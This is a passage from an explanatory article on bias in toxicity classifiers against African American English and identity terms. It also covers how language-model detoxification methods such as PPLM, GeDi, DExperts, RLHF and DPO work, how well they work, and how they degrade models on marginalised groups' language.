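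The study compares accounts' average scores, so it doesn't show how often Perspective misjudged the drag queens' tweets. Someone who understood the conversations would have to label each tweet to find that out. Some of the tweets may have been rude by anyone's standard, and therefore toxic by Perspective's definition, while white nationalists can argue politely that other races are inferior. Suppose one account posts 80 ordinary tweets that score 0.1 and 20 affectionate insults that score 0.9, for an average of 0.26. An account that posts only calm racist arguments scoring 0.2 would look less toxic. The study is therefore good evidence that an account's average score is a poor measure of the harm it does. Prominent performers may also tweet differently from other LGBTQ people.

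Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future tools take into account who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what came before. That could distinguish a joke between friends from an attack in the same words. But they acknowledge that it would mean collecting more personal data about people who already face abuse. For example, a site that allowed a slur only from gay users would need data on which of its users were gay.

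## Why is African American English flagged more often?

Jigsaw could collect harmless sentences containing "gay" because it knew which word to look for. Bias against AAE is harder to correct because AAE differs from mainstream English in grammar, spelling and vocabulary, and no word list covers it. Even testing a classifier for this bias requires thousands of examples of AAE, and tweets aren't labeled by dialect.

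### How a program guesses the dialect

Most studies of this question rely on one program, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets and census records in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took 59.2 million tweets with a location attached, sent by 2.8 million Americans in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial make-up of the local census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

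The program learns four lists of word frequencies, one each for the language of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. It treats every word in a tweet as coming from one of the lists. The probability that a word comes from list *k* is roughly proportional to:

fₖ × (nₖ + 10πₖ) / (n + 10)

Here fₖ is how common the word is in list *k*, n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of those the program currently assigns to list *k*, and πₖ is the share of the author's neighbourhood that belongs to the group for list *k*. If six of nine other words are assigned to the list for Black neighbourhoods and 30% of the neighbours are Black, the second factor is (6 + 3) / 19, or about 0.47. The neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words, about the length of an average tweet in the data. The program goes through all the tweets 300 times, updating the lists as it goes.

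The resulting list for Black neighbourhoods matches what linguists know about AAE. "Talmbout" (talking about) is about 810 times as common in it as in the other lists. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", is about 12 times as common in tweets by people who mostly use words from this list as in tweets by people who mostly use words from the list for white neighbourhoods. This grammatical difference is good evidence that the list reflects AAE, because the program processes only single words, not grammar.

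The program's limits matter for all the research that uses it. A person's neighbourhood only roughly indicates their race, and race only roughly indicates dialect. When researchers apply the program to tweets without a location, it classifies them by their words alone, and it associates some swear words with AAE.

### Twice as likely to be offensive?

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran this program on the 2017 Davidson tweets and the 2018 Founta tweets. The more a Davidson tweet looked like African American English, the more likely annotators were to have called it offensive, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation for "abusive" in the Founta data was 0.36. Correlations were much weaker for the hate labels, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the Davidson data and 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta data.

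They then trained a classifier on each dataset and checked its errors on tweets held back from training.

| Error | AAE tweets | Mainstream tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson classifier wrongly says "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson classifier wrongly says "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta classifier wrongly says "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta classifier wrongly says "normal" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

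These errors are measured against the annotators' own labels, so they add to any bias in those labels. The classifiers flagged too many AAE tweets and too few mainstream English ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, and the Davidson classifier was actually more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on mainstream ones (88%). Annotators had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that nearly always does the same will score well.

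Sap and colleagues then tested tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for mainstream tweets. For tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. In their summary, Sap and colleagues write "up to two times" for both comparisons, but the ratio for self-identified African Americans is about 1.5.

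In December 2018, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with African American English on the Founta tweets but only 0.06 on ordinary tweets, where dialect accounted for well under 1% of the variation in scores. Striking pairs of sentences are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, but even a weak correlation can matter to someone whose tweet scores just above a threshold.

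### Five datasets, then two words

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, asked whether the problem was limited to a couple of datasets. They trained a simple classifier, based on words and short phrases, on each of five datasets: the Davidson tweets, the Founta tweets, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, a related set that Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label, and tweets that Golbeck and colleagues had labelled for harassment. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people who, by Blodgett's estimate, wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in mainstream English.

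| Training data | Label | AAE users | Mainstream users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
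| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The only label applied less often to African American English was "racism" in Waseem and Hovy's data, which the classifier rarely used. Hiring activists to label tweets didn't prevent the gap. Tweets in African American English were also labeled as spam more often, which is odd because swearing doesn't make a tweet look like an advertisement. This suggests that the classifiers were responding to more than rude words.

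The AAE users may have written more of the words that annotators object to. To check, Davidson and colleagues repeated the test using only tweets with the n-word (in the "-a" spelling, which many African Americans use casually), and then only tweets with "b*tch". Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, Waseem and Hovy's classifier labeled 14.7% of those by AAE users sexist, compared with 10.0% of the others. The Davidson classifier was slightly less likely to label the AAE tweets hate speech, at 58% against 65%.

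The conclusion that the bias tends to persist goes further than the results support for the Davidson and Founta classifiers. When their labels are added up, both flagged about 99% or more of the tweets with either word, whoever wrote them, which left almost no room for a gap between dialects.

But the same figures show that these two words can't explain the original result. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of the AAE users' tweets and 8.4% of the others, but only about 4% of the AAE users' tweets and under 1% of the others contained either word. Without those tweets, it would still have flagged roughly 19% of the AAE users' tweets and 8% of the others. Sap and colleagues reached a similar result by removing one word at a time and recalculating their correlations. The correlations held except for the "hateful" label in the Founta data, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without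 the n-word.

### Searching for slurs

One cause is how researchers find tweets to label. Abuse is rare, so most projects search for words that often appear in it. AAE users wrote about 7% of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues used. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of everyone else's, so AAE users wrote about 53% of the tweets containing it. A search for that word would return a collection that was about half AAE, and every tweet in it would contain a word that many annotators find offensive. In that collection, "finna" and "talmbout" would appear mostly in tweets labelled offensive, so a classifier trained on it would learn the same kind of false association as with "gay".

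The 2017 Davidson tweets came from a search like this, and they produced the largest gaps. Search terms can't be the whole explanation, though, because Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random, and their "abusive" label still had a correlation of 0.36 with AAE.

### Swear words or grammar?

A classifier that flags AAE could be reacting to word choice, such as "ass", or to grammar, such as "he be working". Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tried to separate the two. They trained two BERT-based classifiers, one on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets, and ran them on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's program rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. In about 6,000 of these, they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

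| Label | With swear words | With replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly have a large effect. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, repeated this part of the experiment and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the drop depended on how they replaced the words. Both classifiers still flagged more than half of the cleaned-up tweets, about twice the rate for the 50,000 as a whole. Some of this is due to poor rewording, since the replacement fully worked in only 78% of a sample of 50. For example, "Brittany dry butt" was still classed as offensive, which is a reasonable label.

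To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues picked out tweets with phrases such as "they was", "he be" and "ain't nobody". The Davidson classifier called between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each of four grammatical categories offensive, compared with 28% of all 50,000 tweets. They conclude that these features have little effect. But every tweet in the comparison was already AAE, and a tweet without "he be" may well contain some other AAE feature that wasn't on the list. The result therefore shows only that tweets with these features are called offensive about as often as AAE tweets in general. Testing whether the grammar itself raises a score would require comparing the tweets with the same sentences in mainstream English, which they leave to future work.

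### What annotators do when they know the dialect

The labels may also be wrong. Prejudice may be one reason. In the later study of annotators' beliefs, Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Annotators may also mistake a friendly remark for an insult simply because they don't know AAE.

The 2019 paper includes an experiment on this, in which Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets. Each tweet received five ratings in each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and others were told that its author was likely Black, white or Latino, based on the dialect. The table shows how many answered "yes" for the AAE tweets, rather than "maybe" or "no".

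| What the annotators knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing the dialect cut the "yes" answers to the first question by more than a fifth. For the second question, only the effect of race was statistically significant.

Annotators in both informed conditions got a label and instructions stating that the n-word and the ending "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The instructions about race also included worked examples marked "not toxic". Some of the effect may therefore come from annotators following the instructions rather than understanding the tweets better. Some may also come from white annotators, about three quarters of the total, not wanting to look prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise.

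An annotator who understands AAE will accept "I saw his ass yesterday" but still object to a real threat in AAE. One who has only become more lenient towards Black authors will let both pass, which would leave the target of the threat worse off. The published results combine all the AAE tweets, so they don't show whether annotators became more understanding or only more lenient. AAE speakers also didn't identify which tweets were harmless. The first question asked whether a tweet could offend *someone*, and learning the tweet's dialect doesn't change that. The drop in offensiveness ratings therefore suggests that annotators were answering a different question, probably about what the author meant.

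The experiment shows that annotators label the same words differently depending on what they know and what instructions they receive. The original labels therefore can't be treated as facts about the text, though the experiment doesn't show that the new labels are correct.

### Is the program detecting a dialect or swearing?

The most serious objection to this research is that the AAE estimates and the abuse labels may depend on the same words. If Blodgett's program counts "b*tch" as a sign of AAE and annotators count it as a sign of abuse, the estimates and labels will correlate even if nobody reacts to the dialect itself. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found some support for this. They used a program to sort about 75,000 Founta tweets into 30 topics by vocabulary. Most topics had little to do with either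 AAE or abuse. One topic, made up of cursing, was closely tied to both, and it accounted for more than half the words of a typical abusive tweet that was 80% likely to be AAE. Another, with cursing, personal attacks and pornography, was also common in abusive tweets but became rarer as AAE became more likely.

Many of the tweets in the AAE cursing topic were not attacks. One was a complaint about Mississippi. Even if profanity explains why such tweets are flagged, whether the flags are errors depends on the definition of toxicity. If the definition excludes friendly swearing, flagging these tweets is an error that mostly affects people who swear this way. Founta and colleagues' definition of abusive language can include profanity used to show strong emotion, so many of the same flags would be correct under it.

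The overlap makes the 46% false positive rate an unreliable estimate of how much harmless AAE gets flagged, because the rate depends on both the dialect program and the disputed labels. The "twice as likely" figure has the same weakness. Random mistakes by the program are less of a worry, because they mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, recommends having people label the dialect instead.

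The result for self-identified African Americans withstands this criticism better because it doesn't use the dialect program. But it assumes that Black and white participants' tweets were equally toxic on average, which nobody checked, and it measures race rather than dialect. The priming experiment also withstands the criticism, since it compares ratings of the same tweets. Neither result shows that a classifier would flag AAE that contains no swear words.

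### Fixing the model or fixing the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several debiasing methods on the Founta tweets, with "abusive" and "hateful" merged into one toxic label.

In debiased training, a small model first learns to predict toxicity from the dialect probabilities alone. The main classifier then trains alongside it, so that it gains little from learning the same association. Researchers discard the small model after training. Another method filters the training data, for instance by keeping only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a classifier, on the theory that a model can get easy tweets right by using a shortcut.

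The last fix was to change the labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets labelled toxic in mainstream English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

| Training | False positives on AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
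|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The last two columns cover tweets by people who had stated their race. Debiased training barely helped. Keeping the hard tweets reduced false positives on AAE, but the gap between Black and white authors stayed about the same. Relabelling narrowed that gap by roughly a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

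This makes sense if the labels are part of the problem. Debiased training stops a model from using shortcuts to predict the labels, but it can't correct labels that are wrong. The false positive rates may also be unreliable, because the test tweets have the same doubtful labels.

The relabelling is also flawed because GPT-3 often removed the profanity along with the dialect, turning "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", so the method partly just excuses swearing. Zhou and colleagues warn against using it in practice, since GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and recommend hiring AAE speakers to label the tweets. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025) reports somewhat better results with simple fixes, but only with careful attention to how the training dataset represents each dialect.

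### The same request in two dialects

More recent tests still find a gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 mainstream ones. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the mainstream ones. But he chose the tweets with Blodgett's program and assumed all of them were harmless, so the old objection applies in full. Reclaimed slurs also remain a problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) found that all the moderation systems they tested did worst on reclaimed slurs from Black communities.

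In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) compared the same content in mainstream English and African American English (AAE). They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image-generation requests in AAE, then ran both versions through NSFW-T, a small classifier that blocks unsafe requests. It wrongly flagged 15.6% of the mainstream versions and 32.4% of the AAE ones. The score for one request, for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, rose from 0.07 to 0.69, although the AAE version added no swear words.

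Unfamiliar spelling might confuse any classifier, so they also added random typos to the mainstream requests until, by a standard measure of similarity, the text had changed as much as the AAE version. Typos didn't account for the effect. This is the best evidence that AAE's spelling and grammar can raise a score even without profanity, but it is limited because a language model wrote the AAE. Spellings such as "da window" and "sittin'" may be closer to a caricature than to what a speaker would type into an image generator.

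The direction of the error also depends on the tool. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30.0% of the harmful requests in mainstream English but only 26.9% of the same requests in AAE. It flagged almost none of the harmless requests in mainstream English.

When Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T with equal amounts of mainstream English, AAE and four other dialects, the penalty went away. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they could give each AAE request the label of its mainstream original, so no annotator could mislabel it by misreading the dialect. Real tweets have no mainstream original, so someone who knows the dialect has to label them.

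## How is a language model detoxified, and does it become less toxic?

Every detoxification method needs a way to separate toxic text from the rest. This is usually a classifier or the labelled comments used to train one. If the classifier wrongly treats African American English or the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the language model can learn to avoid them.

### Counting the worst of 25

For several years, the usual test was RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the dataset whose scores shifted when Jigsaw retrained Perspective. Its sentences come from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A language model continues the first half of each sentence 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues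 recalculated this measure for UDDIA. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

OpenAI's GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on harmless ones. The much larger GPT-3 did about the same. The 48% is high partly because it counts the worst of 25 attempts. If all the prompts were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of a toxic continuation on each attempt would be enough to produce it:

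1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48

Some harmless prompts also invite a rude ending, for example by stopping after "full of". Perspective's scores were less reliable on text written by a model, with a correlation with the researchers' own judgements of 0.65 for GPT-2's output, compared with 0.83 for web pages.

### Further training on harmless text

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) began as a way to specialise a model. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took models that had finished their general training and trained them further on text from one field, such as biomedicine. Gehman and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2, with harmless text as the field. They scored a web corpus with Perspective, kept about 150,000 of the least toxic documents, and trained the model on them by ordinary next-token prediction. This gradually moved the model's probabilities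 towards the kind of language in those documents.

Further training on non-toxic documents reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. Banning a list of swear words and slurs only reduced it from 48% to 43%, so most of the toxicity didn't depend on those words.

The 150,000 documents were roughly the least toxic 2% of the corpus. Given Perspective's biases, they probably contain little African American English and few sentences about gay people.

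### Changing the model's hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the model's weights alone and intervened while it was writing. Their method is known as PPLM. A language model stores lists of numbers, called hidden states, for the tokens it has already processed, and uses them to predict the next one. PPLM changes these numbers before each new token:

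1. A small classifier estimates from the hidden states how toxic the text is.
2. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each number would raise or lower that estimate.
3. It moves the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the estimate, and repeats this 3 to 10 times. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, because otherwise the text soon stops making sense.
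4. The model predicts the next token from the altered numbers.

Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on Jigsaw's labelled comments. PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% on phrases that other researchers' software had generated to provoke racist output. Results for ordinary openings were mixed. The share fell from 12% to 4% after the word "Jews" but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks".

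All these calculations make PPLM slow. It took 14 seconds to generate each continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 per prompt instead of 25. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability of any method they tested, at 17% on harmless prompts, but fewer continuations mean fewer chances to write something toxic. With a 2.6% risk per continuation, plain GPT-2 would score only 23% if it generated 10.

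### Reweighting each word

GeDi is much faster because it uses a second, smaller language model to judge the possible next words. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained this model on Jigsaw comments, each marked as toxic or non-toxic, so it can estimate how likely a word is in either kind of comment. Comparing the two estimates gives the probability that the text will be non-toxic if that word comes next. The program then changes the main model's probabilities by this rule, where *w* is the strength of the detoxification:

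new probability ∝ model's probability × (non-toxic probability)ʷ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program still has to divide the results by their total to make them add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible next words:

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Non-toxic probability | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| New probability at w = 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
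| New probability at w = 5 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

At a strength of 1, the products are 0.30 and 0.36, and 0.30 / 0.66 is about 0.45.

Now suppose the first word is "gay", the sentence is harmless, and the small model should have given it 0.9 as well. If it had, the word would keep its probability of 0.6 at any strength. The mistake divides the word's odds by 1.8 at a strength of 1, and by 1.8⁵, or about 19, at a strength of 5. Krause and colleagues used a strength of 30, at which the word would appear about once in 30 million times. In practice, GeDi adjusts for the length of the text, so a single word usually affects the non-toxic probability less than in this example, but a high strength still magnifies small errors into large ones.

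On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), people rated 100 of GPT-2's continuations 1.45 on average. With GeDi the average was 1.17, and they rated the writing slightly better. An early version of GeDi sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. The small model couldn't confidently classify a text as non-toxic until the text was finished, so GeDi favoured ending early. Krause and colleagues fixed this by setting the small model to treat a text as probably harmless from the start.

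Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. They trained an "expert" on Civil Comments that no annotator had called toxic, and an "anti-expert" on those that at least half the annotators had. The rule is similar:

new probability ∝ model's probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)ᵅ

With α set to 2, a word that is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert has its weight cut to a quarter. Words that are common in all online comments are about equally likely under both, so their weights barely change. About 650 toxic comments were enough to reduce toxicity as much as GeDi did, so a developer with a different definition of toxicity could label a small set of comments and use those instead.

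Liu and colleagues compared the methods on harmless prompts, using a larger version of GPT-2 than Gehman and colleagues used. Perplexity here measures how well a still larger model predicts the output, which is a rough indication of fluency.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52% | 25 |
| PPLM | 52% | 33 |
| DAPT | 36% | 31 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60 |
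| DExperts | 13% | 32 |

PPLM made almost no difference in this test, although limited resources meant it was run on only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts. The ranking may not hold for other models. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that DExperts did poorly on OPT-6.7B but better on others.

### Choosing among several answers

The simplest method, output filtering, needs no access to the model's probabilities. The model generates several answers, a classifier scores them for toxicity, and the user gets the one with the lowest score. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used 10 answers when they compared how much detoxification harms speakers of different dialects.

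Filtering works only if at least one of the model's answers is acceptable. If 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are toxic, four independent answers will all be toxic less than 1% of the time, but if 90% are toxic, this will happen 66% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that filtering did poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely continued them harmlessly.

### Preference training

In chat models, most of this work now happens during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

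1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that those ranked higher get higher scores.
3. The language model writes new answers, and training adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

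None of these steps needs a toxicity classifier. What counts as toxic depends on about 40 contractors, the instructions OpenAI gave them and the screening test it used to choose them. The test favoured people who were good at spotting harmful output. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Toxicity was only one of the things OpenAI's labelers had to weigh. When ranking answers for training, they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI originally asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful". It replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class, because the labelers had to guess how someone would use the answer.

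InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were prompted to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues call this a small improvement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The preferences can be generated automatically, as Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did for 24,576 pairs in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations, and PPLM, steering towards toxicity instead of away from it, produced the others. The classifier that guided PPLM was trained on Jigsaw's comments, so the definition of toxicity still came from Jigsaw's annotators.

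After detoxification, GPT-2's average toxicity on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. It now continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". Lee and colleagues found that the parts of the model that make swear words more likely had barely changed. The model could still write toxic text, but small changes throughout it meant that the prompts activated those parts less.

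*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes a study in which models were less toxic after instruction and preference training, but the choice of preference method had little effect on toxicity.

### Do people agree that the text is less toxic?

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough check of whether lower scores mean less toxic text. The DeepMind team tested three methods, separately and together, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: filtering the training data with Perspective, applying PPLM, and filtering the output by using a separate classifier to choose among up to four continuations. Their strictest training filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, which was 78% of the corpus.

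| Version | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

At least three annotators then rated each of 300 continuations from each version, following a slightly adapted copy of Perspective's instructions. The human toxicity ratings also fell, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings. Detoxification therefore made the model less toxic as judged by people applying roughly the same definition as Perspective.

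But people found far fewer of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives. The version with all three methods produced only three such continuations for people to rate, so its result means little, but the pattern held across the other versions.

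The share of false positives among flagged outputs can rise after detoxification even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose it flags 120 of a model's outputs, of which 100 are toxic and 20 are harmless. Detoxification then removes 95 of the toxic ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Of the 20 that remain, 15 are harmless, so the share of false positives has risen from 17% to 75%, although the model now produces far less toxic text. The classifier's score is then less useful, because a developer who keeps trying to lower it will mostly be removing harmless text.

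Much of that text would be about particular groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged about a third to be false positives, a third toxic and a third unclear.

The human ratings are also limited by their instructions, which didn't specify whether quoting an insult or neutrally reporting a war crime was toxic. Annotators disagreed about such cases. The instructions also didn't specify how to treat reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model generally shouldn't use them, because it has no identity and can't belong to the group that reclaimed them. On that view, it can be correct to flag a reclaimed slur written by a model even when it would be a mistake to flag the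 same slur written by a person.

### What the filtered model lost

Annotators noticed little difference in grammar or clarity, but the model trained on the most strictly filtered data was worse at predicting text, performing about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Welbl and colleagues report the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Converted to perplexity, their figures rose from about 10 to 12 on the least toxic web pages and from about 14 to 34 on the most toxic. The filter is partly meant to cause the increase on the most toxic pages, but the increase on the least toxic pages is an unwanted side effect.

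Filtering also worsened the model's predictions unevenly across groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for sentences about women. It also worsened them more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans, and most for those about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The original model's perplexity was already about twice as high on tweets in AAE as on tweets in mainstream English, and filtering widened the gap.

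Output filtering seemed fairer, since it increased the loss by a similar, small amount for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can miss severe bias. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, and each text has n tokens, the loss per token can't rise by more than:

−ln(ε) / n

For a filter that accepts one in 100 texts, each 100 tokens long, the limit is 4.6 / 100, or 0.046. A filter could therefore reject nearly everything the model wrote about women and still hardly change the loss. This means a small gap in loss between groups isn't good evidence of fairness, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

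Perspective's scores can also differ between dialects when human ratings don't. After the strictest training filter, the model's toxicity probability was 22% for prompts that were tweets in AAE and 14% for tweets in mainstream English. Annotators rated 100 continuations for each dialect, and their average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

### How toxic are newer models?

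Most recent tests use prompts designed to provoke toxic responses. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, on four small chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Between 34% and 40% of their responses scored above 50% on Perspective, and the worst response from each model scored at least 94%. These figures don't describe ordinary conversations, and some of the scores may be too high because the responses name minority groups. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's leading chatbots, so the results are poor evidence of how toxic those chatbots are.

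Toxicity still depends heavily on the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts often led to toxic replies from every model tested, while harmless prompts mostly led to harmless replies. This is an improvement on GPT-2, which wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for about half of the harmless prompts.

Since chat models follow instructions, researchers can also test how easily an instruction changes their behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests this in models that reason before they answer. Each model continues 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts under three instructions: to continue the text, to write something toxic, and never to write anything toxic even if the user asks. Perspective scores the continuations.

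*TriEval* (2026) uses a language model instead of Perspective to judge toxicity, partly because Perspective's scores change between versions. Researchers can avoid that problem by keeping a copy of the language model, but the results still depend on what that model classifies as toxic.

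## Does detoxification make models worse at the language of marginalised groups?

Early detoxification methods made GPT-2 worse at African American English (AAE) and at harmless sentences that mention minorities. The main evidence is Xu and colleagues' 2021 comparison of four methods. It is harder to say whether detoxification still does this to chat models, because other parts of their training also favour mainstream English.

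### Harmless tweets that became harder to predict

Xu and colleagues applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. All four methods relied on labels from Civil Comments. They left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, so the methods learned from fairly clear cases.

To compare dialects, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in mainstream English. Groenwold and colleagues had selected the 2,019 African American English tweets because Blodgett's program gave each a 99.9% probability of being in that dialect. Mechanical Turk workers had rewritten each one in mainstream English. Xu and colleagues then used Perspective to separate the toxic pairs from the harmless ones. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing any of 26 identity terms, such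 as "lesbian", "Mexican" and "Muslims", and again used Perspective to remove the toxic ones.

Detoxification greatly raised the model's perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended. But it also raised perplexity on harmless tweets, and the increase was larger for those that were in AAE or named a minority. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless mainstream tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets with identity terms. This means the typical probability the model gave the actual next token fell by about half in the mainstream tweets and by about three quarters in those with identity terms.

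Xu and colleagues also varied GeDi's strength to test whether more detoxification widened the gap. Without GeDi, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on their mainstream versions. As they increased the strength, the ratio rose to almost 400.

That figure looks catastrophic, but it depends heavily on the setting, because GeDi's strength is an exponent and magnifies even a small bias. Suppose GeDi's small model gives the typical word a non-toxic probability of 0.9 in mainstream tweets and 0.6 in AAE tweets. Leaving aside the final step that makes the probabilities add up to 1, each unit of strength multiplies the ratio by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. At a strength of 12, the ratio would be:

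3 × 1.5¹² ≈ 390

At GeDi's default strength of 30 it would be more than half a million, although the small model's bias would be exactly the same.

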